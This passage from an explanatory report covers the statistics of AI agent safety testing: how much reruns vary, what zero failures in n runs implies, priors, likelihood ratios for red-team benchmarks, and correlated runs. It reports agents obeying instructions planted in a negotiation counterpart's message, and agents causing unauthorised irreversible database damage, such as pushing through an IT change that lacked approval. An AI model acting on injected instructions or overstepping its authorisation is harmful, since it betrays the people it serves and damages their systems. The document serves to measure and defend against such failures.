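The prompt itself may vary between runs. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompts changed when tests ran past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different outputs on different GPUs, although the outputs would have matched if the date had been fixed.

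Recorded replies from live tools, such as web search, help reproduce a run only while the agent keeps making the same requests. Once the run diverges from the recorded one, the agent may send a search query that has no recorded reply.

Finally, a second language model may play the people in the simulation, and its replies can vary for the same reasons. Liu (2026) points out in *Faithful Delegates?* that when a model plays the other side in a negotiation, the outcome depends on that model too. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests agents that negotiate on a person's behalf, therefore uses fixed rules for the other side's offers and for the person's answers to the agent.

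### How much agents' results vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest of these agent studies. It used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. The study combined three open models, two agent programs and two temperatures (0 and the developers' recommended setting) into 12 configurations. Each configuration ran all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total.

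Depending on the configuration, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes. A developer who ran each version of an agent once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the results repeatable. At that temperature, Qwen3-32B with one of the agent programs solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the pass. The standard deviation was larger than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings of model and program, and unchanged in the other two. This isn't good evidence that temperature 0 makes results less stable, because ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The study doesn't separate the effect of the model server from that of the software environment, which may also have varied.

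The trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For the model DeepSWE-preview with the simpler agent program, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

In one example at temperature 0, an agent was run twice on the task of changing how Django, a web framework, goes through pages of results. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then the first run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed the file's location and searched only there. It found the right file, but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

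Bjarnason and colleagues also looked at how often repeated attempts agree. With its own agent program and the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. About 37% of tasks would therefore be solved in some attempts but not others. These figures measure success on coding tasks, but an unsafe action that depends on an early choice of words could also occur in some attempts and not others.

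To work out how many passes a comparison needs, they use the formula

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

where n is the number of passes for each agent, σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median standard deviation in the study, 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and a one-point difference takes 36.

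An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same across seeds while a safety measure varies. Liu ran Qwen3.5-9B through 1,435 negotiations with each of three seeds. The agent got the right outcome without breaching a duty to its client in 30%, 30% and 29% of them. *Injection compliance*, the share of relevant negotiations in which the agent obeyed an instruction planted in the other side's message, was 57%, 46% and 47%. At most 205 negotiations per seed tested this, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The 11-point gap between the first two seeds is large for chance alone, though less surprising given that it is the widest of three comparisons.

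This affects conclusions about safeguards. A program that blocked unauthorised commitments appeared to reduce injection compliance from 57% to 35%, a fall of 22 percentage points. Measured against the 46% from the second seed, the fall would be 11 points.

### When to aim for identical reruns

Bitwise repeatability is most useful for debugging. Suppose the office assistant deletes a protected record in one run, and the team wants to know whether a clearer instruction would have prevented it. If the run replays exactly, the team can change the instruction and see whether the record survives. Otherwise, the record might survive the second time for unrelated reasons, and the team would need many runs of each version to tell. With a hosted model, the team can still feed the assistant's recorded actions back into the simulator. That shows what the actions did to the company's files, but not how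 the assistant would have responded to a different instruction.

Distributional reproducibility is enough to support a claim about a failure rate, and is often all that a hosted model allows. Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars when the computing budget allows, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

The team should also test the assistant at the temperature its users will get. With the simpler agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A team that switches to temperature 0 to make its runs easier to repeat may measure an agent that behaves quite differently from the one it plans to release.

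Determinism alone adds no evidence that an agent is safe. As Qin, Du and colleagues note, a server that produces the same wrong output every time still meets their definition of determinism. If "New York City" had been an unsafe action in the Feynman experiment, the ordinary server would have had a failure rate of about 0.8%, because the phrase occurred in 8 of its 1,000 answers. On the batch-invariant server, all 1,000 answers were the same, so the failure count would have been either 0 or 1,000. A count of zero would be evidence about only one answer, repeated 1,000 times, and users of the ordinary server would still face the 0.8% failure rate.

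## What zero failures in n runs says about the failure rate

If the office assistant's 1,000 runs are independent draws from one distribution and the failure detector catches every unsafe action, a count of zero is strong evidence against high failure rates but hardly any evidence against very low ones. An assistant that fails in 1 of every 10 runs on average would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 runs, while one that fails in 1 of every 10,000 would have no failures in 1,000 runs about 90% of the time.

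### Deriving the bound

If the assistant fails with probability p in each run, it completes a single run safely with probability 1 − p. For independent runs these probabilities multiply, so the chance of no failures in n runs is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is about 0.004%, so the team can more or less rule that rate out. At 0.1%, the chance is 37%, and a clean result would surprise nobody. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

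(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 runs the bound is 0.299%, or about one run in 334. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

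| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | As a frequency | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 in 3.9 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 in 34 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 1 in 334 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1 in 3,339 | 0.03% |

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to one of its examples. An old contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of 167 patients given a new agent had the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The new agent may well be safer, but this result is little evidence of it, because 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no reactions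 about 78% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote that surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended that readers of such claims calculate 3/n, which they called the "maximum risk". That name is too strong, because the true risk can be higher than 3/n.

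A team can also use the formula before a study, to work out how many clean runs it will need:

| To bound the failure rate below | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The same numbers apply to any event that either happens or doesn't. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) reports that a program that flags AI-written text would have to process 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm before its developers could bound the false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

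The office team has enough runs to bound its failure rate below 1%, but only a third of the number needed to bound it below 0.1%. Each scenario has 50 runs, which give an upper bound of 5.8% on that scenario's failure rate.

Readers can easily confuse the two percentages in such claims, the failure-rate threshold and the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether to accept an AI controller from an outside supplier. The buyer runs the controller in a simulator, calculates an upper bound on its failure rate and accepts it only if the bound is below a chosen threshold. The threshold is the highest failure rate the buyer will tolerate, and the confidence level is how sure the buyer wants to be that the controller meets it. With a threshold of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, a controller would pass after 45 runs without a failure, and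 its supplier could then advertise "95% reliability".

### What the 95% refers to

If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.4% and many teams each test it with 1,000 fresh runs, about 1.8% of the teams will see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.299%, which is too low. Every other team will see at least one failure and calculate a bound of 0.47% or more, which is above the true rate. The method is therefore wrong for about 1.8% of the teams, within the 5% that it allows. If the true rate is 0.2% instead, 13.5% of the teams will see no failures, and their bound of 0.299% will be correct.

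All the teams that see no failures report the same bound, so they are all wrong if the true rate is 0.4% and all right if it is 0.2%. The 95% therefore can't be the probability that a bound from a zero-failure study is correct. Calculating that probability would require knowing how plausible each failure rate was before the study.

The bound does not predict zero errors in future either, as *Two Conformal Constructions* warns. An assistant whose true rate was exactly 0.299% would fail about three times, on average, in its next 1,000 runs. Some people have instead treated three as a "reasonable" upper limit for the number of events in a future study, an idea that Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) reject in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. At that rate, there would be a 35% chance of four or more failures in the next 1,000 runs.

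The 0.299% figure is not an estimate of the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, and no number of clean runs can show that it is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in tests that sample a model's answers and look for harmful ones. If the sample contains none, the lower bound on the rate of harmful answers is zero. The data then fit both a model that never gives harmful answers and one that rarely does.

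The bound also depends on the confidence level and on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. At 99% confidence, the office team's bound rises to 0.46%. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, has an upper end of 0.37%. Teams should therefore report both choices.

### Why ordinary error bars vanish

Researchers often report a measured rate plus or minus two standard errors. For n runs with a measured failure rate r, the standard error is:

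SE = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

When r is zero, the standard error is also zero. The office team would report a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0%, as if it were certain that the assistant never fails. It would get the same result from ten runs or from one. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that the common approximate methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events.

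The problem also affects tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, plotted error bars for models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some bars had no width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. In simulated tests with 100 questions, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The usual remedy is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, published in 1934. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the team would have had a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than it did. For zero failures, this is the bound derived above. If one of the 1,000 runs had contained an unsafe action, the bound would have been 0.47%, and with two it would have been 0.63%. A single failure therefore raises the bound by more than half.

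Statisticians disagree about whether Clopper–Pearson is the best choice. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower, because Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary. GS and colleagues choose Clopper–Pearson because its coverage is never below the stated level, whatever the true rate or the number of runs.

GS and colleagues have the better argument for zero-failure results. The one-sided Wilson bound for 1,000 runs with no failures is 0.27%. If the true rate were 0.28%, about 6% of teams would see no failures and report a bound that was too low, which is more than the 5% error rate they claimed. Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were close enough to 0% or 100% for this problem to matter much.

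### Adding prior beliefs

Unlike a confidence level, Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the failure rate is below some value. The team starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible it considers each failure rate before the study. It multiplies the prior probability of each rate p by the chance of zero failures in n runs at that rate, (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, which describes the team's updated beliefs.

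The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the 18th century to work out the chance that the sun would rise the next day. His *rule of succession* gives the probability that an event will happen on the next trial, after it has happened s times in n trials:

P(next) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 1,000 clean runs, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 that the next run contains a failure. The posterior probability is 95% that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is again 0.299%.

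The *Jeffreys prior* is another common choice for people who want to assume as little as possible. It gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The extra weight near 0% lowers the upper limit to 0.19%.

A third kind of prior allows for an assistant that never fails. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and otherwise considers all failure rates equally plausible. After 1,000 clean runs, the team should be 99.9% sure that the assistant never fails. But most of the rates in the uniform part of that prior were never realistic. Clean runs easily rule out rates such as 50%, and ruling them out makes it look likely that the assistant never fails.

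Now suppose the team thinks an assistant that can fail would do so in at most 0.1% of runs. The team still gives a 50% probability to the assistant never failing, and spreads the other 50% evenly over failure rates between 0% and 0.1%. The same 1,000 clean runs raise the probability that the assistant never fails from 50% to only 61%.

| Prior | Chance that the next run fails | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
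| Uniform | 1 in 1,002 | 0.299% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2,002 | 0.19% |
| 50% never fails, otherwise uniform up to 100% | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 50% never fails, otherwise uniform up to 0.1% | about 1 in 6,200 | 0.08% |

A short program with a proof of correctness might never fail, but a language model that samples its words gives every token some probability, however small. A failure rate of exactly zero is therefore hard to justify for such a model unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens or other software blocks the unsafe action.

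### Arguments over using a prior

Winkler and colleagues argue that a prior should reflect what people already know. In their view, the supposedly neutral uniform and Jeffreys priors are not neutral, because each puts half of its probability on rates above 50%. No radiologist would think that a new contrast agent had an even chance of harming most patients. Neutral priors also give different estimates when the data contain no events, so the choice between them matters.

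They apply a more informed prior to the contrast-agent example. They suppose that a radiologist, before seeing the report, expects the new agent to have an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old one, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

Winkler and colleagues also argue that a high bound is not always a cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the false-alarm rate gives her a probability of just under 2% of having the disorder. With a prior based on expert advice, they put it at 5.3%. The "conservative" figure overstated the false-alarm rate and so understated the probability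 that she had the disorder. Likewise, a safety team deciding how seriously to take an alarm should not simply use the upper bound as the false-alarm rate.

The main argument against priors is that they can determine the answer without anyone noticing. Winkler and colleagues fitted a curve to the radiologist's two modest-sounding judgements about the contrast agent, and that curve implies about a two-thirds chance that the new agent's risk was below one in a million. Few radiologists would have agreed to that. The weight the curve puts on such tiny risks explains why the average estimate fell sevenfold, from 0.15% to 0.022%, after a report that was likely even at the old risk.

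The problem may be worse for a new AI system. A contrast agent has a predecessor with a long record, whereas a new model may behave quite differently from the last one. The people who know the assistant best may also want to release it. If they choose a favourable prior, readers who don't share it have no reason to accept the conclusion. A confidence bound avoids this dispute, but it leaves out real knowledge and doesn't give the probability that most readers want.

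Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a compromise called *conservative Bayesian inference*. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Of the many priors consistent with those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that least supports the safety claim.

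This caution can greatly increase the number of failure-free runs needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. They then keep only the probabilities which that prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that matches these three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 tasks without a failure, about ten times as many.

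The same approach also works if the assistant might be perfect. Suppose the team assumes only a 50% chance that the assistant never fails, and makes no assumption about how often it fails otherwise. The worst case is then an imperfect assistant that fails in about 0.09% of runs, rarely enough that it could complete the first 1,000 runs without failing but often enough that it could fail in the next 1,000. The probability that the next 1,000 runs are clean is still at least 83%. If the team starts with only a 10% chance of a perfect assistant, this minimum falls to 48%. The result still depends on the starting belief, but readers can now see which belief the team relied on and decide whether they accept it.

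### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about two possible failure rates. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur's measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

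Λ = ((1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low))ⁿ

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means it strongly favours the lower rate.

Kaur takes AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. If a model produces no harmful output, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, so the clean result has barely changed the picture. The office team's 1,000 runs would do a little better:

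| Rates compared | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Ratio after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.0065 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the top row, a clean result is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate. Someone who started with even odds on that rate would put its probability at about 7% after 520 clean prompts and 0.6% after 1,000 clean runs. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. The benchmarks are informative about common failures and become less so as failures get rarer.

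A small test can easily miss a rare failure. StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, has 313 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on a test of that size 73.1% of the time. The figure is 59.4% for 520 prompts and 37% for the office team's 1,000 runs. This probability is also the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% rate to a rate of zero, so the office team's result is only weak evidence that the assistant never fails rather than failing 0.1% of the time.

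Kaur compared only the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of catching a 1% harm rate, but the largest had 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% rate. One suite measures how often a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither counts harmful outputs.

Comparing the failure rates of two versions of a model takes more runs than bounding the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each version.

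Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. If the company considers the higher and lower rates equally likely, and thinks that releasing an assistant with the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as delaying one with the lower rate, it should release the assistant only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or less. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, this takes 915 clean runs, which the office team has. For 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204, and for 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. Even 100,000 independent trials without a failure can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%. For such rare failures, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

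### One failure against a clean sheet

For a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour a lower rate, the clean one more strongly, so the ratio does not mean that a clean test could outweigh an observed failure. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce two or three. A single harmful output is fewer than expected at either rate, so it also favours the lower one.

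Kaur acknowledges that the direction of the evidence changes. With 520 prompts, a single harmful output favours the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is the stronger evidence only if the higher rate is above about 0.13%. Both conditions hold only in the narrow range between these values, where one failure suggests danger and a clean result would have been stronger evidence of safety.

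If the assistant deletes a protected record once and the team can reproduce the deletion, the assistant is capable of it. Further clean runs can show that deletions are rare, but not that the assistant would never delete a protected record.

### Assumptions behind the likelihood ratio

The ratios depend on which two rates the analyst compares. Kaur compares a rate with half that rate because safety reports often claim to have halved a failure rate, but a clean result distinguishes better between rates that are further apart. After 520 clean prompts, comparing 1% with 0.05% gives a ratio of 0.007, which is ten times stronger than comparing 1% with 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that one of the two rates is correct, whereas the true rate could be some other value. It therefore works best alongside the upper bound, which doesn't require the analyst to pick two rates.

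Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The harm rates used to compare the suites are assumptions drawn from sparse published estimates, so the exact statistical power is uncertain. The likelihood ratios also depend on a fixed rule for what counts as harmful, because a stricter rule would count more events and raise the rate.

A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide stronger evidence without more runs. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. A set of fixed prompts used to distinguish a model failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence. A high success rate against unsafe models is not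 enough if the campaign also succeeds against most acceptable ones. If those rates are 90% and 85%, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

To use this approach, the office team would have to estimate both success rates. It could estimate the first by testing an assistant it knows to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate because the team would need an assistant it already knows to be acceptable. The team would also have to count its trials correctly. An expert who sends the assistant 100 messages, choosing each in response to the last reply, has carried out only one trial in Kaur's sense.

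## Which runs count as independent evidence

Suppose the office team replayed one run 1,000 times, with the same world seed, the same agent seed and software that repeats exactly. Every run would be a copy of the first, so the team would have one observation. If that run had no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 95%, so the team could rule out very little.

The invented study's 1,000 runs are only partly independent. Each run has a different seed, but the runs come in groups of 50 that share a scenario. If one scenario makes it easy to delete a protected record by mistake, the assistant may do so under many seeds. Whether this weakens the 0.3% bound, which assumes independent runs, depends on which failure rate the team wants to estimate.

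### New seeds or new scenarios

The narrower rate is the average failure rate over new seeds in the same 20 scenarios. The 0.3% bound holds for this rate even if some scenarios are much riskier than others. Because the seeds are independent and every scenario has 50 of them, uneven risk makes a clean result slightly less likely. With an average failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is 5.0% if every scenario has that rate, and 4.5% if all the risk lies in one scenario, where the assistant fails 6% of the time.

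The broader failure rate is the average over new scenarios of the same kind. Suppose the assistant always deletes a protected record in 5% of such scenarios and never does in the rest. The broader rate is then 5%, but a team that picks 20 scenarios at random has a 36% chance of missing every scenario in which the assistant fails. If that happens, 1,000 runs across those 20 scenarios would all be clean, and the team might report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Running more seeds on the same scenarios would not reveal the failures.

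### The design effect

For the broader rate, the team needs to know how similar the runs of one scenario are to each other. The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures this as the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between scenarios:

r = (variance of the scenarios' failure rates) / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is the average failure rate over all scenarios, and p × (1 − p) is the variance of a single run's result. For an assistant with an average failure rate of 10%, r is 0 if it fails 10% of the time in every scenario, and 1 if it always fails in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the others. If it fails half the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the others, r is about 0.44.

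Correlated runs give a less precise average than the same number of independent runs. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The m − 1 appears because each run is correlated with the m − 1 other runs of its scenario. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective number of runs*, which the team can put into the formula for the upper bound:

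| r | Design effect | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | about 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 | about 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | about 7.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 13.9% |

The top and bottom rows are exact. When r is 1, each scenario fails either on every run or on none, so 50 runs of a scenario provide no more evidence than one.

The rows in between are approximations, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and does not determine the chance of seeing no failures. Different patterns of risk can have the same r but give different bounds. With r at 0.2, an exact calculation gives a bound of 3.1% if the assistant fails in 22.5% of runs in the risky scenarios and never in the others. The bound is 1.4% if the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common smooth curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

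The formula also assumes groups of equal size. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, reported a count of 0 in 141 trials, but the trials came from nine configurations that contributed between 1 and 30 each. Larger groups count for more, so the correct value for m was 26.3 instead of the simple average of 15.7. Earlier drafts of the paper gave a headline upper bound of 2.65%. Allowing for correlation raises it to 8.8% if r is 0.1 and to 41.7% if r is 1.

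The researchers in that study had also set a target in advance, an upper bound of at most 20% with each configuration counted once. With their method, meeting it takes at least 16 configurations without an event. They had planned for at least ten, but ten would give an upper bound of 27.8% even if none had an event.

### Why clean data can't supply the correlation

The office team can't calculate r from its own results. With no failures, there is no variation to divide between scenarios and seeds, and the data look the same whether r is 0 or 1. Most standard methods for grouped data fail for the same reason.

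In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the usual starting point for such methods in AI testing, Miller (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for scores in the same group rising and falling together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements these calculations. But if every run scores zero, both the clustered and ordinary standard errors are zero.

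*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, uses a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random from the data to see how much the result varies. The researchers chose it because trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. The method is sensible when some runs failed, but the office team's 20 scenarios were all clean, so every draw would be clean too and the result would show no variation.

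Statistical models have the same difficulty, because they can separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question only if the data include both right and wrong answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance that NIST published in February, uses a model that makes this separation. On two groups of questions where AI models averaged about 83%, NIST found that the questions about tables differed more from one another, while answers to each logic question were less consistent.

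Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give unreliable intervals in small tests, and recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. This model gives an answer for all-zero data, but the prior then determines how much the groups vary, so the team indirectly chooses r by choosing the prior.

Earlier data on similar systems is a better source. Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this approach with mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Estimating the correlation from a separate set of questions, and widening the intervals to match, raised it to at least 93%. For the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that results from ten earlier agents were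 enough to predict the spread of a typical new agent's score to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two software projects.

The correction worked less well when Qiu scored each problem by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. A team therefore needs to estimate the correlation, r, from the measure it plans to report. The office team could take r from an older version of the assistant that did delete protected records, but a correlation between successes on ordinary tasks would be a weaker guide.

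Published correlations vary widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured values from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model, on GAIA, a test of AI assistants. With 50 runs in each of 20 scenarios, a correlation of 0.304 would leave about 63 effective runs and a bound of 4.7%, and 0.774 would leave about 26 effective runs and a bound of 11.0%. The correlation of 0.48 in *ClawsBench* would give a bound of 7.1%.

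A team with no credible value for r can count each scenario once. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out, pooled three runs of each configuration and then checked its results using only one of the three, chosen at random. This cut each group from about 252 runs to 84, and 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant. Counting each scenario once would leave the office team with 20 runs and a bound of 13.9%. The CDC, the US public health agency, has a stricter rule for its surveys and withholds any percentage with an effective sample size below 30. The office team's effective sample size would be below 30 if r were above about 0.66.

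### How unsafe actions vary between runs

The evidence closest to the office study comes from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026), which introduced a test called AgentRelBench. The test has 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program grades the run without using a language model. It compares the whole database with its starting state and checks for irreversible changes that the task did not authorise, which Khurdi calls damage.

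Khurdi made 2,128 runs with nine models, all at a temperature of 0.6 and mostly with 8 or 16 runs per model-task pair. Khurdi used four models, the development pool, while designing the test. Khurdi then fixed the criteria for success and tested three new models, the held-out pool, before adding two Anthropic models as an exploratory step.

One task asked the agent to move an IT change forward although the required approval was missing from the records. Models from all six families in the study caused damage on this task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine, did so in 5 of 32 runs and caused no damage on the other 19 tasks. The most often any model caused damage on a single task was in 12 of 16 runs.

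A single clean run is weak evidence that a model will not cause damage on a task. In the development pool, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once, yet a single run of such a pair was clean 80% of the time. The held-out figure was 57.5%, or 49.4% when pairs with more damage get more weight, but it rests on only five pairs, fewer than the eight Khurdi had required in advance. The development figure also has weaknesses, because Khurdi had adjusted the tasks to some of those models and had not recorded all the software versions.

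Both figures probably understate the problem, because they leave out pairs that can cause damage but happened not to. A pair with a 5% damage rate has a 66% chance of eight clean runs. Qwen3-32B caused no damage in its first eight runs of one task, then caused damage in 1 of 16 later runs. Khurdi did not add that pair to the 13 because that would have changed the definition after the fact.

The absence of tasks that always cause damage is less certain than the title suggests. None of the five damaging pairs in the held-out pool caused damage every time, but such tasks could still make up as much as 45.1% of damaging pairs. Khurdi also designed most of the tasks to cause damage some of the time, because the test could not have answered the question otherwise. Real office work may contain more tasks that an agent gets wrong every time.

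Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment cannot certify an agent that acts on real systems, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that one run per task is far too few. At the rate observed for Opus 4.6 on the approval task, 18 runs would reduce the chance of seeing no damage to below 5%, and the office team's 50 runs would reduce it to about 0.02%.

Khurdi's estimates of r for damage were 0.124 in the development pool and 0.212 for the 100 model-task pairs from the other five models. With these values, the office team's bounds would be about 2.1% and 3.4%. A third estimate, 0.306, covers only the seven of those 100 pairs that produced damage, so it doesn't suit a team that can't tell which of its scenarios are risky. All three estimates mix differences between models with differences between tasks, and the correlation for a single assistant could be higher or lower.

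### More seeds or more scenarios

As the number of seeds per scenario grows, the effective number of runs approaches the number of scenarios divided by r. With 20 scenarios and r at 0.2, the limit is 100. The office team already has 93, so ten times as many seeds would barely lower its bound, whereas spreading the same 1,000 runs over more scenarios would lower it a great deal:

| Scenarios × seeds | Total runs | Effective runs at r = 0.2 | Approximate bound |
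|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 20 × 500 | 10,000 | 99 | 3.0% |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Miller reaches a similar result for test questions. If their difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times halves the variance of the average score, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds in total.

In AgentRelBench, Opus 4.6 caused damage in about 16% of runs of the approval task. Suppose 5% of office scenarios carry the same risk and the rest are harmless. A team that tests 20 random scenarios with 50 seeds each has a 36% chance of seeing no damage, almost always because it picked no risky scenario. If the team spreads the same 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios with ten seeds each, the chance is 1.5%.

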